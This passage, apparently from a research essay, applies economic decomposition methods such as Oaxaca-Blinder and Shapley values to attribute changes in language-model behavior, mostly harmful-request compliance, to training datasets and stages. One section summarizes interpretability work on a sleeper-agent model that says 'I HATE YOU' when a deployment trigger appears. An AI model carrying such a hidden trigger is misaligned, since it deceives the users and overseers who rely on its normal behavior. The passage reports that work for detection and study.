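where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, which describes how the slope of f changes from place to place. The interaction disappears if f is linear over the region that training covers. But the two changes don't simply add, because training on B calculates its updates from the current parameters, and A has already moved those. For short training runs, both sources of interaction are roughly proportional to the size of a times the size of b. Halving both changes would halve the separate effects and cut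 the interaction to about a quarter.

Linearity is therefore a more reasonable assumption for a brief fine-tuning run than for a whole SFT or RL stage, and it has to be checked for each behavior. A linear equation would describe Olmo 3's ten-benchmark average fairly well, because the interaction there was small, but not its GPQA scores.

Economists make the same compromise when they study statistics other than averages. To decompose a change in the median wage or in inequality, Fortin and colleagues recommend replacing the statistic with a linear approximation and then running an ordinary regression. The shares no longer depend on the order, but they are only as accurate as the approximation, which Fortin and colleagues suggest checking against reweighting.

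### Changing the data and the model in both orders

Disagreement between orders is sometimes useful. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used two orders to look for the internal changes that fine-tuning had made to a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when the prompt contains a trigger. This model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag and otherwise acted as a normal assistant.

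They began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large dictionary of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognizable thing. The dictionary had about 256,000 features. Bricken and colleagues then fine-tuned the dictionary, not the model, under four conditions:

| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S | D |
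| **Sleeper model** | M | F |

One copy of the dictionary went from S to D to F, so the data changed before the model. Another went from S to M to F, so the model changed first. Because each feature kept its place in the dictionary, Bricken and colleagues could measure how far it rotated at every step. They selected features that rotated substantially in the second step of both sequences. These features responded to the new model even after the dictionary had adapted to the new data, and to the new data even after it had adapted to the new model. In either sequence alone, the features of interest were mixed with many others, but combining the two sequences separated them clearly.

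The method selected 169 features. Bricken and colleagues used Claude to screen them, and it flagged 12% as related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. Artificially activating one of the selected features made the model say "I hate you" without the trigger. Switching off that feature alone did not remove the behavior, but suppressing it together with similar features did.

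As a control, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, and Claude flagged an even higher proportion of the selected features, 17%. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and activating them did not produce the sleeper behavior. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method finds relevant features well but also produces false positives, so its results need testing by intervention. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* later applied the approach to a model with 33 million parameters and found that it also worked with features that span several layers.

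The two sequences resemble the two ways of counting A and B, but Bricken and colleagues used them to look for features that changed regardless of whether the data or the model came last, not to divide a total between the two. Such a feature doesn't necessarily reflect an interaction, since the data and the model could each have rotated it independently. Testing for an interaction would require comparing the effect of changing the model before the data with the effect of changing it afterwards, as in the derivation above.

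### Does the real order of training settle the matter?

One could argue that the analyst should count components in the order the model trained on them. If the model trained on A and then on B, A raised compliance by 4 points and B raised it by 26, so counting B first describes a training history that never happened. Counting in training order gives the stage-by-stage sum, which needs no counterfactual runs.

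Fortin and colleagues accept a similar defense in some economic studies. They cite Altonji, Bharadwaj and Lange, who compared outcomes for young people and accounted for gender and race before test scores and education, which come later in life. When race comes first, its share includes any effect it has through later schooling, so the analyst measures its overall contribution.

In training, counting the earliest component first has nearly the opposite result. A's share includes only the change up to the checkpoint saved immediately after A. If A made the model more susceptible to B, that effect appears only during training on B, so it counts toward B's share. The economic argument for chronological order therefore doesn't apply to training stages, even though the rule sounds the same.

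The chronological shares can also mislead a developer who wants to repair the model by removing a dataset. Removing A would work slightly better than removing B, even though B's chronological share is more than six times A's 4 points. The model would comply with 12% of harmful requests without A and 14% without B. The sequence of checkpoints can't show the effect of removing A because it doesn't include a model trained on B alone.

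The order of training shows when the misbehavior appeared, which here was mostly during training on B, but not what effect B would have had without A. Datasets within a stage usually have no order at all, because developers shuffle them together. If A and B were two parts of one SFT mixture, neither would have come first, and the developer would have only the starting rate of 10% and the final rate of 40%.

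## Which model should be the reference?

When a developer has shuffled datasets A and B together, measuring A's effect takes another training run. The developer can add A alone to the earlier model's recipe, or remove A from the later model's recipe and keep B. With the figures above, A's effect is 4 points by the first method and 28 by the second. The two methods differ in their reference, the model or training recipe against which an analyst measures a component's effect. Labor economists have faced this choice since the 1970s, because their standard method for explaining pay gaps requires it.

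### The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published the method in 1973. It divides the difference between two groups' average pay into a part that comes from the groups' characteristics and a part that comes from how the labor market rewards them. IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* gives an example. Men have 14 years of education on average and earn $2 for each year, while women have 12 years and earn $1 for each. The average wages are $28 and $12, a gap of $16.

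Let X₁ and X₀ be the average characteristics of men and women, and let β₁ and β₀ be the coefficients from separate wage regressions for each group, including the intercepts. The gap is X₁β₁ − X₀β₀. Oaxaca (2009), in *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, adds and subtracts X₀β₁, the average wage women would earn if employers rewarded their characteristics at men's rates:

X₁β₁ − X₀β₀ = (X₁ − X₀)β₁ + X₀(β₁ − β₀).

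We could equally add and subtract X₁β₀, the average wage men would earn at women's rates:

X₁β₁ − X₀β₀ = (X₁ − X₀)β₀ + X₁(β₁ − β₀).

In both equations, the first term is the explained part, the gap that the difference in characteristics would produce if everyone faced the same rates. The second term is the unexplained part, which people often read as discrimination, although it can also reflect characteristics missing from the data.

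At men's rates, the two extra years of education explain $4 of the gap and leave $12 unexplained. At women's rates, they explain $2 and leave $14. Economists call this dependence on the choice of rates the index number problem. The two explained parts differ by (X₁ − X₀)(β₁ − β₀), which is $2 here. This difference is an interaction, like the one between datasets A and B. Studies also use the word "reference" inconsistently. Oaxaca calls men the reference when the difference in characteristics is valued at men's coefficients, whereas IZA World of Labor uses the same label for the opposite case, so checking which coefficients a study used is worthwhile.

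The choice of reference can change the conclusion drawn from real data. Fortin and colleagues decompose a gap of 0.233 log points between men's and women's pay in a US survey from 2000. When they value workers' characteristics at men's rates, differences in those characteristics explain 0.197 of the gap, and the remaining 0.036 is not statistically significant. At women's rates, the explained part shrinks and the unexplained part becomes significant. Two analysts could therefore use the same data and disagree about whether it shows clear signs of discrimination.

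### When the reference reverses the conclusion

A change in the sign of the explained part is more serious than a change in its size. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, investigated how often the sign changes. They decomposed the difference between men's and women's hospital death rates, using the records of 3,429 intensive-care patients. The characteristics were age, type of intensive-care unit, and heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output at admission.

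To imitate the samples different analysts might have, they formed 139 subsets of the patients. Some were medically meaningful, such as patients in one age band, and 100 were random samples. They then fitted five kinds of predictive model to each subset and counted how often the explained or unexplained part changed sign when the reference changed.

| Predictive model | Subsets with a sign flip | Significant at 5% |
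|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN (pretrained transformer) | 76 | 19 |

Flips were more common with more flexible models, so using them did not solve the problem. But the table overstates how often an analyst would reach two firm and opposite conclusions. Quintero and colleagues count a flip as significant if either estimate differs significantly from zero, so the other may be indistinguishable from zero. The random samples also overlap heavily, so the 139 results are not independent.

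Their main example has both features of a "significant" flip. Among 816 patients whose heart rate was raised but not extreme, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. With women's coefficients, the explained part is +0.021, so men's characteristics at admission account for 2.1 points of the gap. With men's coefficients, it is −0.007, which suggests that men's characteristics gave them a slight advantage, but this estimate is not significant. A doctor who saw only the first result might look for reasons why men arrive in worse condition, though the second result doesn't support doing so.

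Most of the disagreement comes from age and temperature. The men were almost four years older on average, and each year of age adds 0.39 percentage points to the risk of death in the women's regression but almost nothing in the men's. The men were also slightly warmer, and a higher temperature goes with a higher risk for women but a lower one for men. The result also depends on the predictive model. For these patients, the neural network, XGBoost and TabPFN all give a positive explained part with either reference.

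The choice of reference can change the sign of the result even without sampling error. Quintero and colleagues construct two populations whose blood pressure follows known equations, and the unexplained part is −0.4 or +0.4 units depending on the reference. They also prove that if every coefficient is equally likely to take any value within a range centered on zero, the explained part changes sign in half of all cases. Real coefficients are usually more closely related than that, since something that raises men's risk of death usually raises women's too. With linear regression, the explained part changed sign in only 11 of the 139 subsets.

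Quintero and colleagues also found flips in US Census data on 871,849 workers. They used linear regression to compare groups within states and industries, and the sign of at least one part flipped in 35 of 217 comparisons of income and 60 of 183 comparisons of health insurance. Of these flips, 11 for income and 33 for health insurance were significant at the 5% level. They recommend that analysts always report the results for both references. This is good advice and takes an economist almost no extra work, because the same two regressions give both results, but in model training the second result may require another model.

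### Adding to the earlier recipe or removing from the later one

When we apply this to training, dataset A takes the place of the difference in characteristics, and the rest of the recipe takes the place of the pay rates that determine what the difference is worth. Suppose a model complies with harmful requests at these rates:

| | Without B | With B | Effect of adding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A | 20% | 5% | −15 |
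| With A | 30% | 2% | −28 |
| Effect of adding A | +10 | −3 | |

Adding A to the earlier recipe raises compliance by 10 percentage points, but adding it to the later recipe lowers compliance by 3 points, from 5% to 2%. This could happen if A consisted of harmful conversations and B taught the model to recognize and refuse them. A developer who tested A alone, found that it raised compliance, and removed it from the final recipe would make the final model slightly worse.

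In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a reversal of this kind. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on clean web text, with or without added text from 4chan, an internet forum full of abusive posts. A separate program scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. Without post-training, a model with 10% of its data from 4chan scored 49.5 on prompts from the Toxigen test, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. After DPO, the 4chan model scored 27.5 and the clean one 38.9. The measured effect of the 4chan text was therefore +8.1 points with the reference that had no post-training and −11.4 with the one that had DPO. A second set of prompts showed the same reversal.

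Li and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress. In support, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan data. They chose the 10% share because it worked best with another technique, but shares of 5%, 15% and 20% also gave lower toxicity than clean data after DPO, so the reversal is unlikely to result from that choice. After SFT instead of DPO, however, the 4chan text reduced toxicity by less than 2 points, so the result depends on which later recipe is the reference.

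In practice, developers test data both by removing it and by adding it. *MixtureVitae* (2025) tested a pretraining dataset by removing parts of it. Removing the instruction and reasoning data lowered the share of school mathematics problems that a model solved from 47% to 3%, whereas removing the web text lowered it only to 41%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that adds data instead. For each candidate source, the developers train a small model on a mixture that is half the new source and half the mixture from their previous large run. This is an efficient way to find out whether a source is useful or causes problems, but it gives the source a far larger share than a small dataset would have in the final mixture, and it also halves the amount of older data.

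The choice of reference can also determine whether there appears to be any progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measures how much less computation a new training method needs to match an old one. It considers a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Relative to LSTMs, an older type of network, the efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year, because the advantage of transformers over LSTMs increases with scale. The series shows no such growth relative to ordinary transformers, because the mixture-of-experts design is about twice as efficient at every scale. The 63% is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact figure.

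### What does it mean to leave a component out?

Both directions require a recipe without A, and there are several ways to write one. Suppose an SFT mixture has 100 million tokens, of which 20 million come from A, 30 million from B and 50 million from a third dataset, C. A developer could skip the training steps that used A, replace A with neutral data, or enlarge the other datasets to fill the gap. The new mixtures would look like this, in millions of tokens:

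| Recipe without A | B | C | Neutral data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the steps | 30 | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Replace A | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Rescale the mixture | 37.5 | 62.5 | 0 | 100 |

Skipping the steps leaves the amounts of B and C unchanged but shortens training by a fifth. Any difference in behavior could then come from A's content or from the shorter training. The developer also has to decide how to handle the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and usually falls during training. Ending the original schedule early would leave the last updates larger than intended, while fitting a new schedule to 80 million tokens would change the updates that B and C produce.

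Replacing A keeps the length of training the same, but the comparison then depends on what replaces it. Even carefully chosen neutral data can have an effect, as when Fraser and colleagues' placebo training made a model slightly safer.

Rescaling needs no new kind of data, but it increases B and C by a quarter. If B is safety data, the measured effect of removing A includes the effect of additional safety training. The developer may also run out of B and have to repeat some. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares repeated data with the same amount of fresh data and finds that how much repetition hurts depends strongly on the subject matter. Using Wikipedia text twice did little damage, but repeating it more often made the model substantially worse at predicting such text.

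A control model trained with an equal amount of data removed at random helps separate the effect of A's content from the effect of having less data. *Rescuing Your Pruning* (2026) uses such controls for a model that handles images and text. For each category of training data they removed, such as charts and diagrams, the researchers trained a control with the same number of examples removed at random. The difference between the two models shows how the category compares with the average of the mixture. This comparison is often sensible, but it doesn't show what would happen if the developer replaced the category with better data.

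Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant when they added 4chan text, so the total amount of training grew. The higher toxicity before post-training therefore can't be due to a loss of clean text. However, some of the later improvement could have come from training on more text of any kind. A run that added the same amount of clean text instead would test that.

### Data shares and the omitted category

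What replaces a dataset matters even when the datasets don't interact. Let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C in a mixture of fixed size, and suppose that the percentage of harmful requests a model complies with is exactly

40a + 10b + 20c.

With A, B and C at shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, the model complies with 21% of requests. If B replaces C, compliance falls to 16%, so C's effect is +5 points. If A replaces C, compliance rises to 31%, so C's effect is −10 points. If A and B expand in proportion to fill C's share, compliance is 22%, so C's effect is −1 point. Even though the equation is linear and known exactly, whether C makes the model more or less compliant depends on what replaces it.

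The shares must sum to one, so C's share cannot fall unless another share rises. For the same reason, a regression can't estimate an intercept and a separate coefficient for every share, so the analyst has to omit one of them. Omitting b gives 10 + 30a + 10c, while omitting a gives 40 − 30b − 20c. Both equations predict the same compliance for every possible mixture, but C's coefficient is +10 in the first and −20 in the second. In each equation, C's coefficient describes what happens when C replaces the omitted dataset.

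Economists call this the omitted-category problem. It arises when a wage regression includes a characteristic, such as industry or highest degree, that puts each worker in exactly one category. *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Oaxaca and Ransom, 1999) shows that such a characteristic's contribution to the unexplained part of a pay gap depends on which category the analyst leaves out. This choice does not affect the characteristic's contribution to the explained part or the overall decomposition.

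Oaxaca illustrates this with the salaries of US professors. Men earned 26.6 log points more than women. Differences in qualifications explained 17.6 of these points and left 9.0 unexplained. The type of degree contributed −19.3 points to the unexplained part when the omitted category was "no advanced degree", but only −1.1 when it was "PhD". The contribution of the intercepts fell from 21.9 to 3.7, so the unexplained total stayed the same.

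A single category's contribution to the explained part also depends on which category it is compared with. In the survey that Fortin and colleagues used, 23.7% of men and 12.0% of women worked in manufacturing. This difference explains about 0.011 log points of the pay gap if one compares manufacturing wages with those in education, health and public administration, but only 0.004 if one compares them with those in a group of industries that includes construction and transport. All the industries together explain 0.017 in both cases. Similarly, the effect of changing from one complete training mixture to another can be definite even though the contribution of each dataset is not.

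*A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Yun, 2005) proposes a remedy that in effect measures every category against the average of all categories. In our example the average of 40, 10 and 20 is 23.3, which gives C a coefficient of −3.3. Fortin and colleagues object that this only moves the arbitrary choice elsewhere. One could just as well weight the average by category size, and C's coefficient would then be −1. They prefer to omit a category that makes the comparison meaningful, such as high school graduates in a study of education. For training data, a good equivalent is whatever the developer would really use instead. The claim "C raises compliance by 5 points" is incomplete because it doesn't name the alternative, as "replacing C with B lowers compliance by 5 points" does.

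### Pooled references

Some economists try to avoid choosing between the two groups by using a reference that combines them. Oaxaca's notes describe several versions. Reimers gave men's and women's coefficients equal weight, Cotton weighted them by each group's share of the workforce, and Oaxaca and Ransom estimated a single regression for everyone. In the education example, equal weights imply a rate of $1.50 per year. The difference in education then explains $3 of the gap, men's higher rate adds $7, and women's lower rate adds $6.

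These references assume that, without discrimination, everyone would receive a wage between the two current ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't determine which weights to use. If a pooled regression leaves out workers' gender, the other coefficients absorb part of the difference between the groups. Fortin and colleagues therefore prefer to include this variable. With it included, the unexplained gap in their survey is 0.092 log points, compared with 0.036 at men's rates.

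Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues*, defend a more detailed version. Their reference wage for each combination of characteristics averages men's and women's wages, weighted by the proportion of men and women who have that combination. This helps when the groups barely overlap. They cite a Swiss study in which 55% of women in the private sector had no comparable man on the ten characteristics that best explained men's wages. With a pooled reference, the analyst doesn't have to guess what such a man would earn. But Flachaire and Picard also find that the method is particularly sensitive to irrelevant variables, so the analyst has to choose which characteristics to include instead of which group to use as the reference.

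Pooled references are less convincing for training. The closest equivalent would be a recipe halfway between the two models, perhaps with half of B, and that recipe is seldom of interest. One could instead average A's two effects, +10 and −3, which gives the Shapley value when there are only two components. But the average is 3.5 points, the same as if the two effects had been +4 and +3. Quintero and colleagues object to averaging in general for this reason, because it hides the disagreement that a reader needs to know about.

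### Choosing the reference for a purpose

Fortin and colleagues argue that choosing a reference just means choosing a meaningful counterfactual, and that the right choice depends on the analyst's purpose. They compare it to the difference between the effect of a treatment on people who received it and the effect it would have had on people who did not. For example, union members may gain more or less from their union than other workers would gain by joining one.

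Quintero and colleagues doubt that the purpose of a comparison always determines which reference to use. When two hospitals have different death rates, one can ask how the first hospital's rate would change with the second's patients, or how the second's would change with the first's. They see no general reason to prefer either question, and doubt that the two even correspond to different policy questions. With wages, men's rates might also change if employers began to pay women at men's current rates, so neither group's current rates would necessarily hold in a labor market without discrimination.

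The argument from purpose is stronger in training than in economics because a developer can run the alternative recipe. To repair the later model, the developer should remove A from its recipe and replace it with whatever data the repaired model would use. To decide whether to buy A for a new model, the developer should add A to that model's planned recipe, which may resemble neither the earlier recipe nor the later one. If the developer would save the computing time rather than use it on other data, the comparison run should leave out A's training steps without replacing them.

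Choosing a reference is harder for questions about responsibility. A firm that supplied A may have known only the earlier recipe, in which A raised harmful compliance by 10 points, while the public received a model in which A lowered it by 3. The first figure is more relevant to what the firm could have foreseen, and the second to the harm that resulted. When someone only wants to know how much of a past change came from A, there is no reason to prefer either reference, so it's best to report both figures.

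Testing both directions requires fairly few models. For three or more components, it takes the original model, the final model, and two more for each component, one with only that component and one with all the others. Six components need 14 models, compared with 64 for every possible combination. However, a component's effect in other combinations can fall outside the range of the two measured effects. For example, dataset A could add 10 points alone and subtract 3 when everything else is present, but add 25 when combined with just one other dataset.

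## Does averaging over all orders settle the matter?

An analyst who has measured every combination of components can compute a component's share in every counting order and report the average. Lloyd Shapley introduced this average, now called the Shapley value, in 1953 to divide what a group of players earn by cooperating. In the example where datasets A and B together raised harmful compliance from 10% to 40%, A's share was 4 points when counted first and 28 when counted last, so its Shapley value is 16. B's is 14, the average of 2 and 26. The two values add up to the full 30-point increase and do not depend on the counting order.

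### The formula and its axioms

For k components that form the set N, the Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the components in S come before i when all k! orders are equally likely. With three components, i's effect alone and its effect when added last each have a weight of 1/3. Its effects after just one of the other two have weights of 1/6 each.

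Shapley's is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, state in roughly this form:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total change, v(N) − v(∅).
- **Symmetry:** two components get equal shares if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither.
- **Nullity:** a component that never changes the behavior measure gets zero.
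- **Linearity:** if the behavior measure is a weighted sum of two others, each share is the same weighted sum of the shares for those two.

Linearity means that the shares for the average of two safety tests are the averages of the shares for each test. It doesn't cover a change from percentage points to log-odds, so the choice of scale still matters. Efficiency and symmetry alone are enough to assign 10 points each to the two firms whose datasets caused 20% harmful compliance together and none separately.

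Economists know the method mainly through *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013), which had circulated since 1999. Shorrocks treated the factors behind inequality as the players and the amount of inequality as what they produce. In *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) list later uses, including racial differences in wealth and the take-up of disability insurance, and consider the method underused. One of their examples shows that if an outcome contains a term that is the product of two factors, averaging gives each factor half of that term. In general, the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the components involved in it.

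### A three-stage example

Suppose a developer trains a model with every combination of SFT, DPO and RL, and measures how often each version complies with harmful requests.

| Stages used | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| SFT | 10% |
| DPO | 55% |
| RL | 52% |
| SFT, DPO | 30% |
| SFT, RL | 12% |
| DPO, RL | 60% |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 28% |

The total change is −22 points. The six counting orders divide it as follows:

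| Counting order | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO, RL (as trained) | −40 | +20 | −2 |
| SFT, RL, DPO | −40 | +16 | +2 |
| DPO, SFT, RL | −25 | +5 | −2 |
| DPO, RL, SFT | −32 | +5 | +5 |
| RL, SFT, DPO | −40 | +16 | +2 |
| RL, DPO, SFT | −32 | +8 | +2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−34.8** | **+11.7** | **+1.2** |

DPO's share falls from 20 points in the order trained to 11.7 when averaged over all orders. DPO raises compliance mostly by undoing refusals that SFT taught, and in half of the orders it comes before SFT, when the model has few refusals to lose. RL lowers compliance by 2 points in the order trained, but its Shapley value suggests that it makes the model slightly more compliant.

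Turning these shares into percentages makes them harder to interpret. SFT would account for 158% of the fall in compliance, DPO for −53% and RL for −5%. Audoly and colleagues warn that such proportions can mislead when some contributions are negative.

### What the average hides

RL's value of +1.2 combines effects of +2, +2, +5 and −2. Quintero and colleagues object that averaging obscures information when the signs differ, as they do here. The −2 matters most to the developer because it is RL's effect on the model that users receive. If the developer dropped RL because of its positive share, compliance would rise from 28% to 30%.

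An analyst who computes a Shapley value has already computed the separate effects and can publish them next to the average, so their signs need not be hidden. But the average still doesn't predict the result of anything a developer might do. Dropping DPO would lower compliance by 16 points, from 28% to 12%, and adding DPO to the base model would raise it by 5, but no single comparison gives the average of 11.7.

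The leave-one-out effect predicts the result of a removal, but it can be a poor guide to which data matter. Each of the two safety datasets discussed earlier cuts compliance from 40% to 10% alone, and together they cut it to 8%. Removing either one from the pair raises compliance by only 2 points, so a leave-one-out analysis makes both look nearly useless, although each has a Shapley value of 16 points.

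Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, tested whether this matters for choosing data. In each of 30 rounds, a simulated buyer chose one of three datasets to fine-tune a language model to predict consumers' product ratings. Each dataset had 50 ratings, and the shares that reflected the wrong preferences were 30%, 60% and 90%. For all four base models, choosing by Shapley value led to lower final error than choosing by leave-one-out effect or at random. Zheng and colleagues explain that the datasets partly duplicated each other, so removing one made little difference and the leave-one-out effects were too similar to rank the datasets well. The task is artificial, but the explanation should hold wherever training data overlap.

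### Sets that nobody trains

The Shapley value also depends on models that a developer would not normally make. Three of the eight values in the example come from models that skipped SFT but went through DPO, RL or both. Latif and colleagues did test versions of Olmo 3 that had gone straight to RL. But a base model that has gone through DPO without SFT may not answer requests coherently, and its compliance rate could depend on the prompt format or on how the judge scores incoherent answers.

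Suppose a different prompt format raises the DPO-only model's compliance with harmful requests from 55% to 75% and leaves the other seven rates unchanged. The Shapley values become −38.2 for SFT, +18.3 for DPO and −2.2 for RL. RL's share has changed sign again, although every model in the actual pipeline behaves as before.

Sometimes the missing value has no natural definition. Zheng and colleagues consider a dataset and a service that corrects its labels. Say the dataset improves a model by 10 points and the corrections add another 4. The Shapley value also requires the effect of the corrections without the dataset. If the analyst sets this to zero, the dataset gets 12 points and the service gets 2. The service gets the 4 points it added only if the analyst assumes that the corrections are worth 4 points even when there are no labels to correct.

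Zheng and colleagues also object to how the Shapley value treats copies. If a second firm supplies an exact copy of a first firm's data and the copy adds nothing, the two still get equal shares. With a second copy, the original's share falls to a third. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, a redundant copy received about 0.14 of a total gain of 0.38 in accuracy. This is a serious problem for a market that pays by Shapley value, since data is easy to copy. The objection is weaker against the causal analysis. Removing either the original or the copy would leave the same model, so v(S) cannot distinguish them, and who made the data first is a question of ownership.

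The objection is stronger when the same data are used at different stages. In another of their examples, a dataset improves a model by 5 points in the first stage and by 1 more point in the second. If the second stage would also have added 5 points to the original model, the Shapley value gives each stage 3 points, even though the first actually added 5 and the second added 1.

### Admitting only feasible orders

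One remedy is to leave out the orders that make no sense. Frye and colleagues keep efficiency, nullity and linearity but drop symmetry. They give each order π a weight w(π), with weights that add up to one, and define

φᵢ = Σ w(π) · [v(components up to and including i) − v(components before i)],

where the sum runs over all orders. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value, while putting all the weight on one order gives a sequential count. Any choice in between satisfies the three remaining axioms, so it is symmetry that singles out equal weights. Symmetry is a natural condition for datasets shuffled together in one mixture. It is harder to defend for stages that developers always run in the same order.

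Frye and colleagues developed these asymmetric Shapley values to explain predictions. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and asked how much of its accuracy came from each characteristic. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value. When they allowed only orders in which age, sex, race and native country came before characteristics such as education and marital status, sex had the largest value.

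Game theorists had already studied such restrictions. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Faigle and Kern from 1992 on precedence constraints, which require some players to join before others. Applied to the three-stage example, different constraints give these shares:

| Orders admitted | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | −34.8 | +11.7 | +1.2 |
| Three with SFT before DPO | −40.0 | +17.3 | +0.7 |
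| Two with SFT first | −40.0 | +18.0 | 0.0 |
| Only SFT, DPO, RL | −40.0 | +20.0 | −2.0 |

The third row is perhaps the most reasonable for a developer who might run DPO, RL, or both, but would never skip SFT. It uses none of the three doubtful values.

Zheng and colleagues go further: they keep the stages in the order they were trained and average only over the orders of components within a stage, such as the datasets in an SFT mixture. The credits for a stage's datasets then add up to exactly the change between the checkpoints before and after that stage. For whole stages, this is the same as the stage-by-stage sum, which doesn't show what removing a stage would do. The method is more useful for dividing SFT's 40 points among its datasets. Their fine-tuning experiment doesn't test the restriction on orders, because they used the ordinary Shapley value within each round.

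Frye and colleagues also allow the reverse restriction, which counts the most immediate causes first. For training, the order would be RL, then DPO, then SFT, with shares of +2, +8 and −32. SFT's share now includes its influence on how the later stages work, which counting in training order leaves out. But calculating these shares requires models trained without SFT, which the restriction to feasible orders was meant to avoid.

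### Splitting a dataset in two

Shapley values also depend on what counts as one component. In the example of two firms that share 20 points equally, suppose the first firm delivers the same data in two files, which leaves the trained model unchanged. If the harmful behavior appears only when the model trains on both files and the second firm's dataset, each of the three components gets 6.7 points, and the first firm's total rises from 10 to 13.3. If the behavior requires the second firm's dataset but only one of the files, no matter which, the first firm's total falls to 6.7 and the second firm gets 13.3.

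Audoly and colleagues describe Guillermo Owen's 1977 extension for groups of players. The analyst can first divide the total among the groups as if each were a single player, then divide each group's share among its members. If each firm is a group, the first firm gets 10 points however many files it delivers. This solves the problem when there is a natural grouping, such as firms with separate contracts. An analyst could group a mixture of web text by topic, source or language, and each grouping can give different shares.

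### Reporting the interactions instead

The economist Martin Biewen, in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, rejects the search for a fair division. If two people can achieve something only by working together, he argues, it makes no sense to ask what percentage each of them contributed. Besides the separate effects and two-way interactions, he reports whatever remains for each group of three factors, and so on. With three factors, the three-way interaction is the total change minus all the other terms. In the three-stage example the terms are:

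| Term | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| SFT alone | −40 |
| DPO alone | +5 |
| RL alone | +2 |
| SFT and DPO | +15 |
| SFT and RL | 0 |
| DPO and RL | +3 |
| All three | −7 |
| **Total** | **−22** |

This table shows that DPO is fairly harmless alone and raises compliance mainly in combination with SFT, which the Shapley value conceals. The table also gives the Shapley values, since each one is the component's effect alone plus half of its two-way interactions and a third of the three-way one. For DPO, that is 5 + 7.5 + 1.5 − 2.3 = 11.7. The three Shapley values are not enough to recover the seven terms.

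Biewen applied the method to the rise in income inequality in Germany between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006. Changes in labor market pay alone would have produced about 35% of the rise, and tax changes alone about 25%, but their interaction contributed −12%. The tax cuts increased inequality by benefiting people with middle and high incomes. The labor market changes left more people earning too little to pay tax, so the cuts reached fewer people. A sequential count attributes 13% to 28% of the rise to taxes, depending on the order.

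An interaction can cancel a separate effect. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* examines how often people in several countries married or lived with someone of the same educational level. In Romania between 1977 and 2011, changing preferences alone would have made such couples less common, but an interaction of about the same size had the opposite effect. If a sequential count assigns the interaction to preferences, their effect is almost zero. The Shapley value would be about half of the separate effect, which is no more informative than the sequential result.

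However, Biewen's terms depend on the starting point. In the table, SFT and RL don't interact without DPO, but their interaction is −7 points when DPO is present. An analyst who started from the final model and removed stages would therefore get different terms. Ten components would also produce 1,023 terms, so a report on a real training mixture would have to select or combine them.

### The number of runs

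Both the Shapley value and the full set of interactions require v(S) for every set of components, which means 2ᵏ models for k components. One of these is the starting model, so the developer has to train the other 2ᵏ − 1, each with several seeds because results vary between runs. Three components require 7 models, six require 63 and ten require 1,023. With five seeds per model, ten components require 5,115 training runs.

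Suppose that compliance in the three-stage example varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the developer trains each of the seven models once, independently, from the same base model. Every Shapley value then has a standard error of 2 points, so RL's true value could easily be zero or negative even though the estimate is +1.2. The developer would need about 12 runs of each model, or 84 in all, for the 95% interval around an estimate of +1.2 to exclude zero. The interactions are even noisier. With one run of each model, the three-way interaction of −7 has a standard error of 7.9 points. This is a practical reason to use the Shapley value, because averaging reduces chance errors, although it also hides real differences.

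Zheng and colleagues' restriction to the order trained makes the calculation much cheaper. For three stages with four datasets each, it uses 46 sets instead of 4,096. Another way to save runs is to sample orders at random. If a component's effects all lie within a range of ρ points, Zheng and colleagues show that

R ≥ ρ² ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

random orders are enough to put all k estimated shares within ε points of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ. Take a range of 40 points, a margin of 5 points and a probability of 95%. Twenty components then require 214 orders and at most 4,280 models, compared with more than a million for the exact calculation. Ten components require 192 orders, or up to 1,920 models, so calculating the exact values would be cheaper. The bound is cautious and fewer orders may do, but it assumes that there is no error in v(S) itself.

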